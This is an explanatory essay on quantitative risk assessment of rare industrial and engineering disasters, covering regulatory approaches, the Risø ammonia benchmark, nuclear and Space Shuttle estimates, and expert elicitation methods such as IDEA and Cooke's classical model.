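Leaving the modifier out has the same effect as setting it to 1. The analyst assumes that the gas always ignites, so the risk looks higher and the company has to add protection. Leaving an accident off the list of hazards, however, makes the plant look safer. Refusing to use an unvalidated number is therefore cautious only if the analyst replaces it with a pessimistic assumption.

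### What engineers use instead

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is often enough to justify an improvement. Once the team notices that a wrongly closed valve could overload a pipe, the company can fit a stronger pipe without knowing how often somebody would close the valve. A HAZOP is less helpful when the team makes 50 recommendations and the company can afford only ten.

Risk matrices are one way of choosing between them. The team places each accident in a grid of likelihood and consequence categories, and the company deals with the worst squares first. Pettitt and Ramsden think a matrix is sufficient in many cases. Miller, a British safety consultant who gave up QRA after using it for ten years, rejects both matrices and QRA in *Quantifying Risk and How It All Goes Wrong* (2018). Miller points out that the categories are often ambiguous. "Unlikely" might refer to one year or the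 plant's whole life, and to one component or the entire site. A matrix also deals with one accident at a time, so it does not show the total risk to a worker who is exposed to 30 of them. CCPS's *CHEF Manual* (2020) describes a screening tool that falls between such methods and a full QRA.

Engineers can use a safety distance instead of calculating how often accidents will happen. They choose a large release, model how far the heat, blast or gas would be dangerous, and keep people further away than that. This requires only the consequence models, which are the part of QRA that researchers can test with trial releases in a desert. The method becomes expensive where land is scarce, and it does not help a plant that already has houses next to it.

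Design codes are another substitute. A code tells the engineer how to build something, such as how thick a pressure vessel's wall must be, so she need not calculate the risk herself. Offshore platforms have long relied on international maritime rules for hazards at sea. Experts developed those rules by judgment, largely in response to earlier accidents. A code therefore reflects a great deal of experience, but it may be no help with a design unlike anything its writers had seen. In Britain, an offshore operator who complies with the maritime rules must still carry out a risk assessment.

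Some critics of QRA would also rather change it than drop it. JPT's *Quantitative Risk Assessments Are Useful but Have Limitations* describes a proposal to link QRA to bowtie diagrams. A bowtie has the accident in the middle, its causes and the barriers against them on the left, and its consequences and the measures that limit them on the right. Managers can use the diagram to track which barriers are working today, whereas a QRA describes the plant as it was when analysts studied it.

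Miller would replace the QRA with a written argument that explains the hazards, the safeguards and why further safeguards are unnecessary. His example is deciding how strong to make the wall of a control room. In a QRA, analysts estimate how often explosions would exceed each pressure, then compare the cost of stronger walls with the deaths they would prevent, which means putting a monetary value on a life. Miller would instead use the HAZOP, the ignition sources, the size of the pipes and the work people do in the area to identify the worst reasonably foreseeable leak, such as a 25-millimetre hole in the worst possible place. He would then use a model to calculate the size of the gas cloud and the pressure on the wall, which must be strong enough to withstand it.

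This is easier to follow than a QRA, and an experienced operator can challenge every step. But deciding that a 25-millimetre hole is reasonably foreseeable and a 150-millimetre hole is not is a judgment about likelihood, even though it contains no figure. Miller replies that an expert can tell whether an event is plausible without being able to say how probable it is. This is convincing when physics settles the question, for example when a metal cannot become brittle at any temperature the plant can reach, but much less so for a large leak that is possible but rare. Two engineers could agree that such a leak is "not reasonably foreseeable" while one expects it once in 1,000 years and the other once in a million years.

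Miller accepts LOPA for deciding how reliable an automatic shutdown system must be, provided the analyst starts from the frequency of the relevant fault, such as a pressure surge. He also uses physical models and measured data on pumps and fires. But he objects to predicting the frequency of major accidents. He says his approach satisfied regulators and saved money, though his evidence is his experience as a consultant rather than a comparison of accident records.

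### Where the law decides

Dutch planners need a number because the rules limit the individual risk at homes near hazardous sites to one in a million a year. Analysts have to calculate that risk with a prescribed method and software, so that teams don't get different answers by choosing their own assumptions. The results can still be wrong, because an error in the standard failure rates would affect every study in the country.

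German authorities have traditionally relied on the consequences of an accident and the distance to housing. Guidance from the German Commission on Process Safety recommends keeping housing 200 to 1,500 metres from a hazardous plant, depending on the chemical, when planners do not yet know the details of the plant. If they do, they can calculate the effects of a standard leak. They do not have to estimate how often that leak would happen, although whoever chose the standard had to decide that larger leaks were too unlikely to plan for.

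The two systems can give different results for the same site. An exceptionally reliable tank holding a very toxic chemical might pass the Dutch test with houses fairly close by, because its calculated failure frequency is so low. Under the German approach, the tank's reliability would count for much less.

Britain required QRA on offshore platforms and later withdrew the requirement. In July 1988 a leak on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea ignited, and the disaster killed 165 workers and two rescuers (Pape, 1992, *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases*). Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that every operator submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an installation is safe enough for its use. He also made recommendations on using QRA, and the government put both sets of recommendations into regulations in 1992. According to Miller,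 the regulations called for "suitable and sufficient QRA". They also required the temporary refuge, where workers shelter until they can leave, to have less than a one-in-1,000 chance a year of becoming unusable.

*Quantified Risk Assessment (QRA) the HSE offshore experience* describes why HSE became uneasy about the results. Consultants did the calculations for the companies that ran the platforms, and paid too little attention to the conditions on each one. Many studies were too theoretical or too broad to help managers find improvements. Once a study had produced an "acceptable risk" figure for a whole platform, the operator became less willing to improve anything. People also came to believe that QRA could demonstrate safety by itself, and relied less on engineering judgment. In a later paper, Miller blames QRA for an accident in a water treatment building, because people using the models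 had focused on the areas with the most equipment.

Miller writes that the 2005 revision removed both the QRA requirement and the numerical limit for the refuge. The government made *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* in November of that year, but they came into force on 6 April 2006. Operators still had to submit an argument for safety, the safety case, which HSE's *A guide to the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005* (2006) calls Cullen's central recommendation.

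### The duty that remains

In Britain, an operator who leaves out the calculation still has to reduce the risk. The operator's general duty is to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means taking further precautions until the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Miller reviewed the main British laws on workplace safety, major accident hazards, offshore installations, nuclear sites and railways. He found no requirement to quantify risks, rank them or show that they are below a tolerable level. Official guidance often refers to such figures, but it is not binding. Miller also reports that regulators have accepted safety cases of his that contained no risk figures, both offshore and for onshore plants with major hazards. This doesn't show that they would accept such a case for every plant.

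Numbers are still a convenient way of deciding what is grossly disproportionate. Suppose that a safeguard costing £1.5 million would reduce the frequency of an explosion from once in 1,000 years to once in 10,000 years. The explosion would kill ten people, and the plant will run for another 20 years. The safeguard would prevent 0.0009 × 10 × 20 = 0.18 expected deaths. If the company values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £360,000, so the safeguard costs about four times what it is worth. A company that considers only a ratio above ten to be grossly disproportionate has to install it. (All these figures are invented, and British law does not fix the ratio.)

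If both frequencies are really ten times lower, the benefit is £36,000 and the ratio is about 42, so the company could refuse the safeguard. The uncertainty in rare-accident frequencies is often at least this large, so the calculation may not settle the question. An operator who wants to avoid an expensive safeguard also has a reason to prefer the lower estimate.

Companies often use QRA for this purpose. Pettitt and Ramsden say that some have used it to show that expensive options were disproportionate, and so avoided costs that could have made a project unviable. Miller understands why QRA is attractive. Regulators tend to ask for more than companies think reasonable, and what one company concedes can become good practice for everyone else. A figure lets both sides agree, though in his view only if they ignore how unreliable it is.

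Without a figure, the operator has to give reasons. Miller's example is a company that does not want to install a firefighting system. QRA models often assume that such systems are 50% effective, without explaining why. Miller would ask which fires could plausibly happen, how quickly they would spread with and without water, where people would be and whether they could escape. If the answers show that the system would do little good, the company has a case for leaving it out. Otherwise, it cannot use the lack of reliable data as an excuse, because in a prosecution under the Health and Safety at Work Act the accused has to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

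## How accurate have estimates of rare disasters been?

Engineers can seldom check estimates of rare disasters against actual events, because there are so few. Instead, they rely on indirect evidence, such as whether separate teams get the same answer for the same plant. This evidence suggests that the estimates are often wrong by a factor of ten or more, although the relative rankings of accidents are more reliable. Nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle are exceptions, because both have failed often enough for a rough comparison with the predictions.

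### What a quiet record can show

Suppose that accidents happen independently at a constant rate of λ per plant-year. The chance of seeing none in n plant-years is e^(−λn), and the 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05

λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 plant-years without an accident, the 95% upper limit on the accident rate is one in 1,000 years. The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 plant-years are too few to establish that. The owner of the new storage tank would need 30,000 tank-years without an explosion to support a claim of one explosion in 10,000 years by observation alone. HSE based its failure rate for LPG tanks on 280,000 vessel-years without a failure. The 95% upper limit from those data is about 11 failures per million vessel-years, more than four times the bound that HSE's analysts drew from them.

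In *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014) point out that 40 years without an accident at one plant is negligible evidence for an estimate of one accident in a million years. A plant that averaged one accident every 1,000 years would still have a 96% chance of going 40 years without one.

An accident is much more informative than a quiet year. If the estimate of one accident in a million years were right, the chance of an accident in the first 40 years would be one in 25,000, so an accident would be strong evidence that the analyst was wrong. Miller gives the example of the Comet, an early jet airliner that suffered a series of total losses before engineers redesigned its windows. But accidents expose only gross underestimates, so an analyst who puts a one-in-a-million risk at one in 10,000 will probably never discover the error.

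Critics sometimes judge risk estimates by counting accidents across a whole industry. *Quantitative Risk Assessments*, a summary of an oil-industry conference paper, mainly cites major fires in the Channel Tunnel in 1996, 2006, 2008, 2012 and 2015, and a rate of about one fire or explosion per refinery every ten years. The summary gives no figure from the tunnel's quantitative risk assessment or from any refinery's, so a reader cannot tell how wrong the estimates were. Five major fires in 20 years would refute an estimate of one in 1,000 years, for example, but the summary does not show that anyone made such an estimate. A count of all refinery fires is also not comparable with a calculated frequency for explosions that kill many people.

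### Seven teams and one ammonia store

If competent teams apply a method to the same plant and get estimates that differ by a factor of 1,000, most of those estimates must be badly wrong. Rae and colleagues use this comparison to test methods. Wide disagreement shows that a method is unreliable, but agreement doesn't prove that it is accurate, because the teams may all have made the same mistake.

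In an exercise that Arendt and colleagues described in 1989, the teams' answers differed by orders of magnitude. After the organisers aligned the teams' assumptions, the answers agreed to within a factor of five. Arendt and colleagues considered the original assumptions "very defendable", so a reviewer who checked any one of the studies might have found nothing to correct.

*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports a larger exercise that ran from 1998 to 2001. Denmark's Risø National Laboratory and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre coordinated it. Seven teams analysed the same ammonia store, which had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and places to unload ships and trucks. One team came from HSE, and the others came from a consultancy, a university and four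 research institutes. The teams visited the site together and shared all their questions and answers. Each team then used its own methods but had to include the same 11 accidents.

Six teams estimated how often these accidents would happen. For the rupture of a ten-inch pipe, the highest estimate was 20,000 times the lowest. Part of the reason was that the teams had not been answering the same question. One had considered 10 metres of pipe and others 900 metres, and they disagreed about how many hours a year the pipe was in use. The organisers fixed details of this kind and asked the teams to recalculate. The table gives the highest estimate divided by the lowest for six of the 11 accidents:

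| Accident | First round | After shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a ten-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture of a four-inch pipe from a pressurised tank | 6,800 | 44 |
| Rupture of the refrigerated tank | 100 | 50 |
| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 620 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

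Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread as basically one to two orders of magnitude, except for the truck's unloading arm. But in their own figures, the ratio between estimates was still above 100 for four of the 11 accidents, and it grew twentyfold for the truck's tank because one team raised its estimate by a factor of more than 600.

The outlier for the truck's unloading arm shows how hard it is to tell which team is wrong. Five teams expected this accident between once in 170,000 years and once in 6.7 million years, while the sixth expected it about once in 480 years. The sixth team considered four causes, which were a broken arm, accidental movement of the truck, a defective flange, and a bad connection. Published failure data existed only for the first, so the team guessed the other three, and its estimate depended mostly on those guesses. Lauridsen and colleagues call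 the result exceptionally pessimistic, and it may be. But a team that uses only the published rate for broken arms is also guessing, because it in effect assumes that causes not covered by that rate never occur.

The teams also disagreed about the consequences. For the rupture of a pressurised tank in light winds, their estimates of how far a lethal concentration of ammonia would spread ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres. For a ship's tank spilling onto water, the estimates ranged from 65 metres to ten kilometres, partly because nobody knew how much of the ammonia would evaporate (estimates ran from 8% to 60%). The teams also interpreted "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank differently. Some assumed that the tank would release its whole contents at once, others that the surrounding concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one that part of the roof would fail.

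Whether such differences matter depends on the decision. The contour for an individual risk of one in 100,000 a year had an average radius of 125 metres according to one team and 1,310 metres according to another. For one in a million a year, the level in the Dutch rule for new plants, the range was only 820 to 1,676 metres. A planner would still draw a very different map depending on which team she hired, but the error is closer to a factor of two than to a factor of 1,000. All six teams also agreed that the site exceeded the Dutch limit for accidents that kill many people. (This was an easy test, because the organisers had invented an unusually dense population next to the plant.)

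The teams agreed most closely on which accidents were more likely than others. In the first round, all six placed the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely, and four placed the failure of the ship's unloading arm among the most likely. But many of the teams' failure rates came from the same handbooks, so comparing their rankings would not have revealed a shared error. The teams also no longer all agreed about the truck's tank after the recalculation, when the team that had raised its estimate for that accident ranked it fourth of 11.

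The seventh team counted how many independent things had to go wrong for each accident, instead of using frequencies. Like four of the other teams, it placed the rupture of the refrigerated tank among the least likely accidents. But it placed the accident involving the truck's tank among the most likely and the one involving the ship's unloading arm among the least likely, while most of the other teams did the opposite. Lauridsen and colleagues attribute the difference to the method, which ignores how strong each barrier is. The exercise therefore gives little reason to think that leaving out the numbers avoids the problem.

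Rae and colleagues reviewed this exercise and similar ones and found that differences of more than a factor of a thousand were common, and that some reached a factor of a million. They found no study that contradicted this. They concluded that QRA in general does not accurately estimate a plant's total risk, though a particular study might. A study needs to be more accurate when its result is close to the limit. In one American assessment of five reactors, the estimated chance of an early death was a tenth of the target for two of them, so an error of more than a factor of ten could have reversed the conclusion that they met it.

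### Miller's objections

Miller cites the Risø exercise as evidence that QRA is unfit for use, though he gets some details slightly wrong. He writes of six consultancies, when there were seven teams of various kinds, and says that three of the 11 spreads exceeded four orders of magnitude, when only two did. He also makes the second round look better than it was by counting one exception instead of four. But his main criticism concerns errors that all the teams would share, which this kind of exercise cannot reveal.

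The most serious problem is in the leak data. Large leaks are so rare that a database may contain none for a given type of equipment. For example, there may be no record of a 150-millimetre hole in a plate heat exchanger, yet some analysts quote its frequency to four significant figures. They plot leak frequency against leak size and extend the curve from small leaks to large ones.

Miller objects that leaks and disasters have different causes. Most of the leaks in the databases come from worn valve seals, ageing gaskets, pitting corrosion and badly fitted instruments. The disasters on his list began with brittle metal, excess pressure, design errors or, as on Piper Alpha, a mistake in isolating and reconnecting equipment. He likens estimating disaster risk from leak data to predicting cancer rates from data on the common cold. If he is right, fitting better gaskets would lower a company's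 calculated risk of disaster but hardly change the real risk. His argument shows that there is little reason to trust the extended curve, but not whether it is too high or too low.

Databases also sort leaks by equipment, which can hide the cause. The gas on Piper Alpha escaped from a flange, but the flange had not failed. Workers had removed a valve for maintenance and left a loose cover in its place, and the next shift did not know. An analyst who files this under "flanges" makes every flange look more dangerous. According to Miller, companies have replaced flanges with welded joints to lower their calculated risk, even though flanges make it easier to isolate and inspect equipment.

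An average rate can also mislead when the risk differs between installations. Suppose brittle fracture is possible at only one of 100 installations. The average rate understates the danger there by a factor of 100 and overstates it at the other 99. An engineer who knows her plant has the vulnerable metal would be wrong to use the average, but she has no better figure.

Miller's other main objection is that analysts treat failures as independent, which was the mistake in the reactor example with the power cuts. Safeguards can also fail together for less obvious reasons, such as depending on the same technician, budget or permit system. Engineers can add a shared cause to the tree, but only if they think of it and can estimate its probability.

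Miller illustrates the danger with a British murder trial. An expert witness told the court that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like Sally Clark's was one in 73 million, which came from squaring the probability of one such death. Squaring assumes that the deaths are independent, but an inherited condition would make a second death more likely after a first. Clark spent three years in prison before a court overturned her conviction. Miller also uses the case to argue that experts can be wrong by a factor of a billion. This is less convincing, because he gets the billion by comparing the probability of two deaths given innocence with the odds of innocence given two deaths. Confusing these two quantities is a different mistake from misjudging how often something happens.

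### Whether comparisons are any safer

Researchers disagree about whether a company can rely on comparisons between risks when it cannot rely on the absolute figures. The usual reply is that it can, and Arendt and colleagues expected studies designed for relative results to avoid many of the problems with absolute figures. Miller calls this a fallacy. In his example, two options have risks of 5 and 4, and the same error could make both up to ten times larger. The difference between them could then be anything from 1 to 10, so he concludes that the comparison is as uncertain as the figures.

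His arithmetic is correct, but it does not support such a general conclusion. Suppose the estimates are 0.5 expected deaths over the plant's life for design A and 0.4 for design B. If the true figures are ten times higher, they are 5 and 4, and design B still has 20% fewer expected deaths. A company that can have either design for the same price should choose B despite the shared error.

The error does matter if B costs more. If B costs an extra £1 million and the company values preventing a death at £2 million, a simple cost-benefit test using the first pair of figures rejects B, because preventing 0.1 deaths is worth £200,000. With the second pair, the same test favours B, because it prevents one death, worth £2 million. Miller is therefore right about cost-benefit analysis, the use he has in mind, but wrong about ranking.

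He adds that real options nearly always involve different assumptions, so their errors will not be fully shared. That is true, but they usually share some errors. For example, an engineer might compare two ways of protecting a control room from the same gas leak. The estimated frequency of the leak might be wrong by a factor of 100, and the estimated effectiveness of each protection by a factor of two. Each absolute risk estimate could then be wrong by a factor of 200, but the ratio between them by at most a factor of four. A comparison is most trustworthy when the options differ in one well-understood part and share everything else.

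Another reply is that QRA is worthwhile even if nobody believes the total risk figure. Arendt and colleagues give the example of a plant where every serious accident requires the same control computer to fail. The analysis would reveal this, and the company could install a backup without knowing the accident frequency. George Apostolakis, an American nuclear engineer, defended QRA on similar grounds in 2004. According to Rae and colleagues, he argued that quantification helps engineers prioritize accident scenarios, combine knowledge from different disciplines and see where more research is needed, but he did not defend the total risk figure.

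Miller, by contrast, writes that ten years of using QRA gave him no new insight into safety and only put numbers on what engineers already understood. Rae and colleagues side with Apostolakis. They consider the benefit plausible but unproven, and admit that nobody has tested the claim by comparing plants that used QRA with plants that spent the same money on other safety work.

### The Reactor Safety Study

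The best-known early attempt to calculate the risk of a nuclear power station was the Reactor Safety Study, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study. His team built event trees and fault trees for two American reactors and estimated that a reactor's core would melt once in 20,000 reactor-years, with an upper bound of once in 3,000. Some of their other figures were much lower. Rae and colleagues mention events estimated at nine in ten million per reactor-year. By the 3/n rule, confirming that figure would take more than three million reactor-years without such an event.

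The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) commissioned a review of Rasmussen's reactor safety study from a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis, which reported in 1978. Lewis's group could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but believed that Rasmussen's team had "greatly understated" the uncertainty. It blamed poor data and weak statistics, among other things. It still approved of the method and wanted the NRC to use it more, especially to decide which kinds of accident deserved attention. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it did not consider the overall risk figure reliable.

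Two months later, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. Until then, regulators had concentrated on the sudden rupture of a large pipe. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk. The team had not analysed a reactor of that design, but it had identified this kind of accident four years earlier.

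The estimate of how often meltdowns happen was less accurate. By the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years. Five large reactors had had a core meltdown: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one meltdown per 2,900 reactor-years, or one per 4,800 if Fukushima counts as a single event. Both rates are several times higher than the central estimate and close to the upper bound.

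This comparison is rough because Rasmussen's team studied two American reactors, not a Soviet design or a Japanese site exposed to tsunamis. The United States alone has had one such accident in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. With only one event, the 95% interval for the rate runs from about one in 900 to one in 200,000 per reactor-year, which easily includes the original estimate. Half a century of operation has therefore not shown whether the estimate was right for the reactors it described.

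The study suggests that it is worth modeling the risks of a new technology early, but without publishing a narrow range. The model drew attention to accidents that regulators had neglected, though a careful qualitative study might have done the same. The published range was narrower than the data justified, and the NRC had to withdraw its support for the headline figure within four years.

### The Space Shuttle

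NASA had largely stopped making numerical estimates of risk before it built the Shuttle. Trudy Bell and Karl Esch reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 1989 that, during the Apollo programme, General Electric had put the chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and returning them at below 5%. NASA's leadership feared that such figures would do irreparable harm and allowed no more of these studies. Apollo then succeeded in six of its seven landing attempts, and all seven crews returned. The estimate had been much too pessimistic, and NASA had abandoned the method instead of correcting the model.

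NASA managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers thought it was closer to one in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman reported both figures in 1986 in an appendix to the report of the official inquiry into the loss of *Challenger*. He pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

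*Challenger* broke up on the programme's 25th flight. The 24 successful flights before it could not have settled the disagreement between the engineers and the managers, since the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of one loss in eight flights. The accident nearly settled it, because the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights was about 22% if the engineers were right and one in 4,000 if the managers were. NASA lost a second Shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, and the final record was two losses in 135 flights, or one in 68.

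After *Challenger*, NASA returned to probabilistic risk assessment. A 1995 study for the agency put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about one in 145 per flight. In 2011, NASA's analysts reviewed the whole programme and concluded that the risk had been about one in ten on the earliest flights and one in 90 on the last ones. They already knew about the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents and the faults behind them, so their estimates do not show that they could have predicted the risk.

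A much simpler estimate did about as well as the detailed study of 1995. A range safety officer, whose work Feynman described, found that one in 25 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets had failed. Allowing for improvements, he estimated that a mature rocket would fail once in 50 flights, or perhaps once in 100 with special care. The Shuttle had two such rockets, which doubles the risk, so even with special care the boosters alone would destroy the Shuttle on about one flight in 50. This was close to the final record partly by luck, since a booster caused only the first of the two losses, and foam from the fuel tank caused the second. But the estimate needed only a count of similar rockets, which was available before the Shuttle had flown, and it was enough to show that one in 100,000 was not credible.

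## How are probabilities obtained from experts?

The range safety officer could estimate the Shuttle's risk from a long record of earlier rocket flights. The owner of the new storage tank may have no such record, but she can ask specialists. Expert elicitation is a procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities from specialists when direct data are lacking. A good procedure clears up misunderstandings and can show which specialists are overconfident. The final number still depends heavily on how the analyst combines the answers, and if the event is unprecedented, there is no record to check the number against.

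### An elicitation from start to finish

*A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) explains the process to doctors who run trials of treatments for rare diseases. These trials often have too few patients to give a clear result alone, so the doctors combine the data with what specialists already believe. The owner of the tank could follow the same steps.

Her analysts start by defining an event that somebody could check: a tank of this design, in normal service, explodes and kills at least one person outside the plant within 20 years. "How likely is the tank to explode?" would be too vague, because it gives neither a period nor a level of harm. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, recommend describing an experiment that is possible in principle but not in practice. Here,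 the experiment would be to run 10,000 such tanks for 20 years and count the ones that kill somebody outside the plant. Two specialists from outside the panel then check that the question is clear.

Next, the analysts recruit 10 to 20 experts. The experts need to know the subject, but Jiang and colleagues warn that years of experience and publication records are poor predictors of accuracy. People with a stake in the result should not be on the panel. Those who are keen to take part may also hold stronger opinions than those who are not, so the analysts should record why anyone declines. One team of trial designers chose at random from the eligible experts to reduce this bias.

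The experts receive a file of the relevant evidence and some training, including a practice question such as what the temperature will be at noon tomorrow. Each expert then privately gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best estimate, and her confidence, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between the first two.

The analysts show everyone's answers on a chart without names, so that the panel considers a junior engineer's estimate as seriously as a famous professor's. A facilitator asks why the answers differ, and the panel might discover that its members were answering different questions, as the teams in the ammonia exercise were. The experts then revise their estimates in private. The analysts combine these estimates, ask the experts to approve the result and publish the method. Preparation takes two weeks to four months, and the elicitation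 takes two to six weeks.

### Four protocols

These steps follow the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Three other protocols are widely used, and they differ mainly in whether the experts talk to each other and how their answers are combined.

| Protocol | Contact between experts | How the answers are combined | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous written answers and comments, over several rounds | Often the median of the last round | No |
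| IDEA | Discussion between two rounds of private estimates | A formula, often an equal-weight average | Optional |
| Sheffield framework (SHELF) | A meeting led by a facilitator | The group agrees on one distribution | No |
| Cooke's classical model | Sometimes a discussion beforehand, but separate answers | A formula that gives more weight to experts who did well on the test | Essential |

The Delphi method, which RAND researchers developed in the 1950s, keeps experts apart so that nobody can dominate, but this also prevents them from questioning each other directly. IDEA is a modified Delphi that lets the experts talk but does not ask them to agree. According to *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used IDEA, earlier research had found that sharing information makes Delphi-style forecasts more accurate. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues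 (2025) chose IDEA for estimating the risks of AI-assisted cyber attacks.

In the Sheffield framework, experts first write down their own judgments and then agree on what an impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. The owner gets a single distribution that the panel has argued over and accepted. But forceful people can pull a group towards their view, and the agreed distribution can hide a disagreement that she would want to know about. In Cooke's model, the experts instead agree in advance to use a scoring rule and to accept whatever distribution it produces.

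### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the model in the 1980s. Experts answer target questions, which are the ones the client cares about, and test questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn but the experts don't know. Cooke calls the test questions seed or calibration variables. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), for example, the test questions concerned past changes in food prices and the target questions future ones.

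For every question, an expert usually gives three values. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the lowest, a 50% chance that it lies below the middle one and a 95% chance that it lies below the highest. Her three values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers if she is well calibrated. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formulas. The analyst measures how far her results depart from those shares:

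T = 2N Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

N is the number of test questions, sₖ is the share of true answers that fell in interval k, and pₖ is the share that should have. The calibration score C is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by bad luck. (Statisticians will recognise a p-value from a chi-squared test with three degrees of freedom.)

An expert could score well on calibration by giving enormous ranges, so Cooke added an information score. The analyst takes the smallest range that covers all the experts' values and the true answer, and widens it by 10% at each end. If rₖ is the fraction of this range that interval k occupies, the information score for one question is:

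I = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

An expert's information score is zero if she spreads her probability evenly over the range, and it rises as she concentrates it. The analyst averages this score over the questions. The expert's weight is proportional to her calibration score multiplied by her average information score, or zero if her calibration score is below a cut-off.

Suppose that three experts answer ten test questions, each with a range from 0 to 100, and give the same three values every time. The answers are invented, and the cut-off is 0.05:

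| Expert | Values given | True answers in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 50, 80 | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.155 | 57% |
| B | 40, 50, 60 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.116 | 43% |
| C | 45, 50, 55 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0% |

Expert C was the most precise, but six of the ten answers fell outside her ranges when only one should have, so she gets no weight. Expert B missed four but still gets 43% of the weight, because ten questions are too few to rule out bad luck. If she missed at the same rate over 20 questions, her calibration score would fall to 0.006 and expert A would get all the weight.

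In a real study, the analyst scores the weighted combination on the test questions as if it were another expert. She then picks the cut-off that gives the combination the highest product of calibration and information, rather than using a conventional value.

### Does performance weighting work?

An alternative is to give every expert the same weight, which needs no test questions. Early comparisons favoured Cooke's model, but the researchers scored the combinations on the same questions they had used to set the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) raises this objection and adds that the comparisons measured success by the same score that the model is designed to maximise.

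The target questions would provide a fairer test, but their answers rarely become known. Researchers therefore set the weights using some of the test questions and score the result on the rest. The first attempts, which left out one question at a time, gave mixed results. Robert Clemen found in 2008 that performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40.

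In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) reply that leaving out one question is biased against performance weighting. They imagine two experts who give a coin an 80% and a 20% chance of landing heads. It lands heads and tails equally often, so weighting the experts by how well they predicted the tosses gives them equal weight and a combined prediction of 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert, who now gets four times the weight of the second. Together they give the missing tail a probability of only 32%. A missing head also gets 32%, because removing it favours the second expert, so the combination looks worse than it is whichever toss is left out.

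Colson and Cooke instead set the weights using 80% of the test questions, compared the methods on the rest, and averaged the results over every way of choosing the 80%. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended this to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of performance weights doing better in 42 or more studies would be about one in five million.

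The gain from performance weights came from narrower ranges rather than better calibration. On the held-back questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights, while a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. The case for performance weights is therefore stronger for a client who mainly wants a precise estimate than for one who is worried about the far end of the range, as she would be with a catastrophe.

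The weights can also be unstable. In a 2018 study of melting ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 test questions. When the analysts set the weights using different selections of 13 of those questions, eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0% to 100%. Cooke and colleagues accept that their results support the method in general but not any particular set of weights.

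Critics also doubt that a short test can tell experts apart. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe, who calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Cooke's studies typically use about ten questions. Calleo adds that the questions are often related. If several concern food prices in the same year, one bad harvest can push all the answers above an expert's upper limits and make her look badly calibrated. Calleo estimates that the 18 to 21 questions in three social-science studies carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

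Cooke and colleagues tested whether the differences between experts were noise. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, creating imaginary experts who each had a random mixture of the panel's answers. If real experts differed only by luck, the average calibration score of the real panel should beat 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. This is good evidence that some experts are consistently better than others at the test questions, although Cooke and colleagues suggest that luck may explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels. But it doesn't show that those experts are also better at the target questions. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) lists this as one of the model's main assumptions.

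### Combining 0.1%, 1% and 50%

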